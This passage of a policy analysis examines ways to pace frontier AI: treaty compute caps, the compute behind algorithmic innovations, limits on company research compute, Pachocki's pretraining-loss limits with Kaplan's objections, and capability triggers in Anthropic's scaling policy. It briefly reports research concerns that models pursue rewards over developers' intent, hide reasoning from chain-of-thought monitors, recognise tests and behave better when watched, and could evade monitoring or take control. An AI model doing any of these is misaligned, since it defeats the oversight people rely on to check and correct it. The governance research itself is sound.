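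Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. An AI treaty could likewise fix its purpose and voting rules and leave the thresholds to a technical body. That would work well for small adjustments. But lowering the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP would outlaw activities that were legal when countries joined, and their parliaments would probably not consider that a technical change.

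Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They outline a gradual approach that begins with tracking chips and sharing information. The United States and China would later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate a ban on runs above the ceiling. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling in the meantime, each year of preparation lowers the starting ceiling needed to exclude that capability by a factor of three to ten.

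## Whether a cap would slow the research that weakens it

A cap on training compute has to be lowered over time because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute. To test their ideas, though, they must train models, which itself takes compute. If a cap slowed this research, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall more slowly and the cap would stay effective for longer. At the levels in current treaty drafts, a cap on single training runs would probably do little to slow the research. A cap on all the compute a company uses for research could do more, but it is harder to define and check.

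### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

Some of the most important ideas took very little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do in a little over a day. The entry that used the most compute, a method of predicting several tokens at once, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine of the 36 entries needed almost no operations. Most of these nine carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, for example by dividing a model among many chips. Researchers can test them without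 training a whole model, though the tests may still need hundreds of chips for a short time.

The entries in Barnett's list add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could repeat all the published experiments in under five days.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. The table counts the entries in his list that fall below various compute levels.

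| Limit on a paper's experiments (FLOP) | All 36 innovations | The eight from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 (about GPT-2's training compute) | 21 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 8 |

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would not have stopped any of them. The limit would have been even looser than the table suggests, because it applies to single runs, whereas Barnett's figures are totals for all the experiments in a paper.

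However, none of the eight innovations from 2024 fits within GPT-2's training compute. Excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no operations, Barnett finds that the compute behind an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain part of the growth. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. The result for eight H100s is less informative about recent work because he had hardware figures for only 23 innovations, none of them from 2024.

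Laboratories with plenty of chips may run large experiments simply because they can. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also turn to ideas that take little compute to develop and mainly help small models, and those ideas would weaken a low cap fastest.

### Failed trials and tests at scale

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments. If a laboratory tries ten ideas for each one that works, and each takes a similar amount of compute, a success really takes ten times the published figure. He also excludes closed models, whose developers often work at the largest scale, and improvements made after pretraining.

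The original paper on a method may also leave out the test that used the most compute. A method's benefit can depend on the size of the run, so results from a small experiment can be misleading. Companies may have to confirm the method at much larger scale before they rely on it, and later papers often report that work. Barnett describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed.

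With these omissions included, the research could easily take ten or a hundred times the compute listed. A hundredfold correction would bring the total to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, spread over about ten years. A cap on single runs would still allow nearly all of it if researchers divided it into small enough experiments. They would also have less need for very large tests, because nobody could legally use a method in a run above the cap.

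### Whether researchers can replace compute

If experiments need as much compute as these corrections suggest, a limit on total research compute could slow progress a lot. The effect depends on whether a company can make up for missing compute with more or better researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits how much the other can achieve.

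Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. The strength of that response gives σ:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant.

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is their average wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so researchers' labor can substitute for compute quite easily.

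They then tried another version, on the assumption that experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. What matters in this version is the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to

research compute / compute of a frontier training run.

Here the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

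Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in the model, and a company gets ten times as much labour with the same compute. Its effective research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 and does not rise at all if σ is zero.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments nearly constant, but the second version depends on how that number changed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) also call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small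 runs.

Under the second version, a cap on single runs would speed up the search for methods that work just below it if companies kept their chips. Suppose a company has 10^26 FLOP a year for research and its largest models also take 10^26. It can run one full-size experiment a year. If a treaty limited every run to 10^24, the company could run a hundred experiments a year at the largest permitted size. MIRI's draft would partly prevent this, because developers could use only approved methods in monitored runs. Without such a rule, the limit would have to cover research compute as a whole.

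### Restricting the research itself

Barnett thinks compute caps probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal limits, to slow algorithmic progress. A law could forbid researchers to publish methods that make training more efficient, or even to look for them.

A ban on publishing would mainly slow the spread of methods to smaller groups, such as those that learned from DeepSeek's papers. The largest companies already keep many methods secret and would go on improving them. Regulators would also find it harder to tell how fast compute requirements were falling.

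Some supporters of slower AI development want more publication. In *AI 2040*, its plan for an international agreement, the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, explain that this would make an agreement easier to verify and give companies less reason to do research, since their rivals would benefit equally. They think it would be less desirable if the United States did this alone. Under a compute ceiling, full publication would also have a serious drawback, because anyone with enough chips for a permitted run could use the best methods.

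A ban on efficiency research would be hard to define. Barnett's list includes byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens that comes from a 2015 paper on translating rare words. It also includes a technique for programming graphics chips published in 2014, before large language models existed. A ban limited to language-model research would have missed both, while one broad enough to include them would cover much of computer science, including work that makes medical and scientific computing cheaper.

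Enforcement would be difficult too. Universities produced seven of the 36 innovations, and the authors worked in seven countries. In under four days, sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could perform as many operations as GPT-2's training required. Inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss experiments of that size, so governments would have to monitor researchers as well as chips. A ban might still deter large companies, whose many employees could report a violation, but it would deter a small group working in secret much less.

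### Limiting a company's research compute

The AI Futures Project's proposals for American companies limit the resources that go into ideas instead of policing individual ideas. They are part of a wider debate about "pacing" AI, which means deliberately delaying new levels of model capability. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what the word means in practice.

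Lifland and colleagues suggest that each company devote at least 70% of its compute to serving customers and 25% to safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They assume that discoveries from safety research would help capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research.

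To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from that 25%. A company that used that share to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and code out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it as they learned what worked.

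*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. Its example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use the year to put a more lasting agreement in place.

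A limit set as a share of total compute also loosens as the total grows. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning assumed for AI as a whole, 15% of the new total would match the original 64% after about a year. The share would have to keep falling to hold research compute at a fixed level.

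To enforce the limit, companies would record every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In the version on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

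The rule also needs a definition of capabilities research. For instance, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can identify exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They also think it matters little how a company classifies work that uses hardly any compute. That is reasonable for measuring a company's overall effort, but Barnett's list shows that important ideas can come from experiments that use very little compute.

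These limits would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. IFP, a think tank, would therefore shift resources only once automated AI research passed a set level of risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) questions whether capabilities research has to shrink to make room for safety. In Gan's economic model, taking the extra compute for safety only from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research. But new capabilities then arrive on their original dates, so the policy would not help preserve a compute ceiling.

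If only American companies slow down, Chinese ones may catch up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that this would take about a year if American development stopped completely. Chinese companies would also progress more slowly, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer methods to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead. That advantage would become more valuable as AI systems took over research, because more chips could then run more AI researchers.

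### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, suggest that this change has begun. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI's daily tokens would match the work of 20 million researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. The true number could be ten times higher or lower.

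When AI systems do the research, a limit on research compute becomes more powerful because it restricts both the experiments and the researchers. A cap on the size of training runs does not restrict these researchers, since they are not being trained while they read papers, write code and plan experiments.

Progress could speed up sharply if AI research were fully automated. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every four and a half months. They calculate that with full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. The compute needed for a given capability would fall 512-fold in that time, compared with about 14-fold at the current pace. A capability that took 10^24 FLOP at the start would take about 2 × 10^21, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2.

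The calculation assumes that neither compute nor data limits research. It also relies on estimates from years when training runs were growing quickly, though Davidson thinks the resulting upward bias is small. If extra labour is useless without more experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, research effort soon reaches a limit however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress would then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find as methods improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another possible obstacle, a shortage of human labour for the parts of research that AI cannot do.

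Lifland and colleagues also propose limiting this feedback directly, by letting companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI was improving, the further behind the frontier such a model would be, so the rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest. People who doubt that AI can greatly speed up research might accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow research only a little.

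Auditors would have to decide which uses of a new model count as AI research. Lifland and colleagues would like to exempt safety research and testing, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Even this rule depends on an accurate account of a company's chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

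## Limits based on prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Such a limit would not need to change each time pretraining became more efficient, because better methods lower the loss just as extra compute does. But the loss does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining, and each company measures it differently.

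### How to calculate the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

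L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in a four-token passage. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.15. If the model gave the last token a probability of 0.2 instead, the loss would be 0.98. Confident mistakes raise the loss most, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

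Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity, because perplexity is e^L. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test set. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761. The average probability of the correct token (a geometric mean) therefore rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%.

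### Why better methods count towards the limit

Testers measure loss on the pretrained model, so the limit applies however the developer reached that loss. Suppose companies agree not to go below a loss that currently takes 10^25 FLOP to reach. If methods become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches the same loss, and the developer has to stop there. The permitted compute falls as T / g^t, and nobody has to estimate g. The limit also adjusts correctly when a method helps large runs more than small ones, which a schedule with a single rate cannot do.

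Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts this part of the argument. He thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that loss now reflects a model's capability far better than total training compute does. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs and check it during training. Loss keeps falling after models have reached the top scores on older benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

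A loss limit is harder to enforce than a compute cap because inspectors can estimate training compute from the number of chips and how long they ran, but they need access to the model to measure loss. As with a compute cap, better methods make the limit easier to break on unmonitored clusters. A loss limit is therefore better suited to an agreement among a few large companies that admit auditors than to a treaty that has to catch secret training runs.

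### What Pachocki proposed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. He therefore expects surprising new capabilities to come mainly from better prediction. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

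A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to an average probability of 50% for the correct token. Nothing special happens at that level. Pachocki reached his range by extrapolating from recent progress.

He also expects safety checks to get worse as models approach that range. Developers currently rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. More capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down and may recognise tests more often. Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after meeting a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

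*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the full passage, which leaves the industry to choose the first limit and the milestone. The "other measurements" are also undecided. Pachocki gives the range from 0.70 to 0.68 as a forecast about capabilities, not as a proposed limit. A working agreement would need someone to judge whether companies had met the milestone, since a company with a stronger model ready to train would have a reason to declare success.

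*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: comparison between laboratories, a weak connection to practical safety tests, progress outside pretraining, and an unknown floor. The floor is the error E that a perfect model would still have. OpenAI's strongest internal model in November had a log-perplexity of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The internal model removed 18% of Astra's avoidable error if E is 0.6, but only 6% if E is 0.3. Equal reductions in log-perplexity may therefore represent very different amounts of progress, which makes it hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be.

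### The change of pace in OpenAI's data

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, and METR analysed them two days after they were published. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend put the acceleration at between four and ten times.

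The difference affects how much time companies have to agree. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate and 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would take almost a year and a half to reach 0.70. But the faster rate is based on less than a year of data.

It may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, using chips it had acquired in the meantime. The earlier figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, log-perplexity fell by an average of about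 0.04 a year, only twice the rate before the break. If gw is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. But AI systems that help with research could keep it fast, and Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Part of the break could be a measurement artefact. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that recent models, which have trained more heavily on code, might have improved more at predicting code than at predicting other text. OpenAI also says that its test set is small. In 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for that. The change came too early to explain a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier trend look flatter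 or steeper than it was.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open-weight models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text. The three sets of results agreed closely, which offers some reassurance about the code. Mowshowitz also doubts that an artefact explains the break, but neither can rule it out for OpenAI's models, which outsiders can't test in the same way.

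Broad capability scores show no matching break. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning. A model could improve a lot on benchmarks through better reasoning while its loss barely changes, or its loss could fall a lot while its benchmark scores barely improve. OpenAI's models, they suggested, have shifted between the two over time. They offered this as a hypothesis in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If it is correct, a fall of 0.01 in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability, even within one company.

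### Why companies' figures cannot be compared

OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, and Anthropic's had a loss of 0.225. The difference doesn't mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well, because the companies use different test data and Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out. The later tokens in a word are easy to guess from the earlier ones, which lowers the average loss per token.

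Suppose two models predict a 6,000-byte text equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. One model's tokenizer splits the text into 1,200 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.75. The other's splits it into 1,800, so its loss per token is 0.50. A limit of 0.6 applied to both would block the second model and allow the first.

Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens solves this part of the problem. The usual unit is bits per byte:

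bits per byte = (total of −ln p) / (0.693 × number of bytes).

Both models in the example score about 0.22. Ivanov used a normalisation that does not depend on the tokenizer, and he took all his test data from after the models' training data ended, so none of them could have memorised it. A shared test would need both features. It would also need a broad mix of text, since Ivanov's results on single datasets did not always agree as closely as his results on mixtures.

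An independent body would have to keep the text secret so that developers couldn't train on it, and replace it from time to time because models eventually learn from newer data. The new text may be easier or harder to predict than the old one, so testers would have to run some older models on both to convert the limit. Companies would also have to agree on when during training to measure the loss.

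Loss falls between training compute, which is an input, and explosive yield, which is a physical effect. It is a result of training, so it resembles yield more than compute does, but its value depends on which text the testers choose. Seismic magnitude similarly depended on the test site, and explosions of the same yield registered higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. Seismologists could correct for this because each explosion had one true yield, which the United States and the Soviet Union eventually measured on site. A model has no single true loss that its scores on different texts estimate, so an agreement would have to specify the text as well as the limit.

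### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 and published Anthropic's losses going back to 2023. The table lists some of these losses, as 机器之心 reports them, with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
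| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and by about 0.04 a year from then to the strongest internal model in November. This may exaggerate the acceleration, because an unreleased model is placed earlier on the curve than it would be if dated by its release. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss probably did fall faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

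### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan demonstrates this with OpenAI's own models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
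| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses but scores ten points apart. A ceiling on capability needs an upper bound, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

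Ivanov estimated how much progress a loss limit would not prevent. He fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 to the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace would continue under a limit that stopped all progress in pretraining.

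As Ivanov says, the figure may not apply to the leading companies. Under a limit, they would move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, which could speed up that half of progress. On the other hand, open developers learn partly from the outputs of stronger closed models, and they would gain less from those outputs if the closed models stopped improving. Either way, a fixed loss limit would allow more capable models over time, as a fixed compute limit does, though capability would rise more slowly. Companies would have to tighten the limit to hold capability constant.

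Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily raise their measured loss. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that step, train on an additional objective, or use training data whose format is less like the test's. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would give up almost nothing by raising it. But a company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

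Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If it gave every token containing that letter a probability of one in a billion, and one token in 500 contained it, its loss would rise by about 0.04, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger internal model. Auditors would notice this trick if they looked at the errors token by token. They could counter some subtler tricks by briefly training each model on text similar to the test text before measuring its loss, but they would need access to the model's parameters.

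The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe. Companies would start from smaller base models and apply more reinforcement learning, and might move ordinary text prediction into that later stage to keep it out of the measurement. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of what its developers wanted. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

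Kaplan also compares four models that went through the same round of later training. In automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger base models learn more from alignment training. However, Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise a test, so it may have behaved better only because it knew it was being tested. The comparison also doesn't test the case he is worried about, a small base model with much more reinforcement learning than usual.

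Some evidence also supports Pachocki's opposite worry. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the AI systems used as monitors would also improve with pretraining, and he still thinks that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk. The data from both companies are too limited to settle the question.

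Even if a limit worked, companies could use the time to find better training methods, a problem Lorica also draws from Anthropic's reply. The limit would stop them from using those methods to reach a lower loss right away. But once the companies met the milestone and lifted the limit, they could go well past the old level in a single run, so the next limit would have to be ready by then.

Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They thought it was good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development, and would include loss limits in a larger set of rules.

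### Anthropic's counter-proposal

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but never named a concrete measure. In his reply, Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three concrete measurements: a broad score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, taken after all training is complete; tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work humans still oversee. The broad score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. Loss would still be useful because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping costs less.

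Outsiders can't make these measurements on models that companies use only internally, which are the ones most likely to speed up research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, independent testers with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could also run a shared loss test without the companies having to exchange models or data.

Kaplan links the measurements to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under it, a company that has trained a new frontier model would wait a set number of days before using it for capabilities research, which would give evaluators time to test it. On 30 November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and protecting its models' parameters from theft.

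## Triggers based on tested capability

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a set level on tests of what it can do. It is the closest counterpart to a yield limit because it depends on the result of a training run, not the computation used. Like a loss limit, it needs no adjustment when training becomes more efficient. But a test only measures how a model performs on certain tasks under certain conditions.

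### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has included capability thresholds since 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI system could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
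| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Sabotage | Plausibly use its access and autonomy to make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams |

None of these is a test score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It says developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets testers use new methods as they appear, but Anthropic concedes that two companies may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. It would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

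The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below that threshold. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required, at a minimum, security against theft by governments.

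The 2026 version recommends security at about that level for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. Its own plan for automated research includes pursuing ambitious security projects, using AI systems to check logs of all critical AI development for problems, and publishing risk reports. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has promised to do more if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. The argument is reasonable, but the policy has moved from something like a conditional ceiling towards a filter.

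### Retesting after a fourfold rise

Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are slow, so the 2025 policy used a quicker check to decide when to repeat them. Anthropic had to run a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive one. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky areas, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect.

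Unlike a threshold in FLOP, this check responds to better methods. If training runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and a fourfold rise takes

log 4 / log 12 ≈ 0.56 years,

or just under seven months. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, it takes four and a half months. Even if training runs stopped growing, better methods alone would produce a fourfold rise in 15 months at g = 3 and in seven at g = 10. In the slower cases, the six-month limit would usually come first.

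The check still lets through a model with almost four times the effective compute of the last one Anthropic fully tested. That is safe only if the earlier model was far enough below the dangerous level.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Regulators who want a single number need a scale that outlasts individual tests. Models usually reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which it no longer separates the best from the merely good. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* joins many benchmarks of different difficulty. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

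σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together. Its 2025 version used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

The table shows two invented benchmarks, both with α = 0.2.

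| Model's capability (C) | Easy benchmark (D = 120) | Hard benchmark (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 2% |
| 140 | 98% | 12% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.97% | 88% |

The easy benchmark can hardly distinguish between models above 140, but the hard one can. Epoch AI uses models tested on both to place the two benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard ones. As models improve, it can add harder benchmarks and keep the same scale.

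The unit is arbitrary because Epoch AI set it by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, reference points it might revisit. Equal steps are meant to be equally impressive, but this assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the results about as well and space the models differently.

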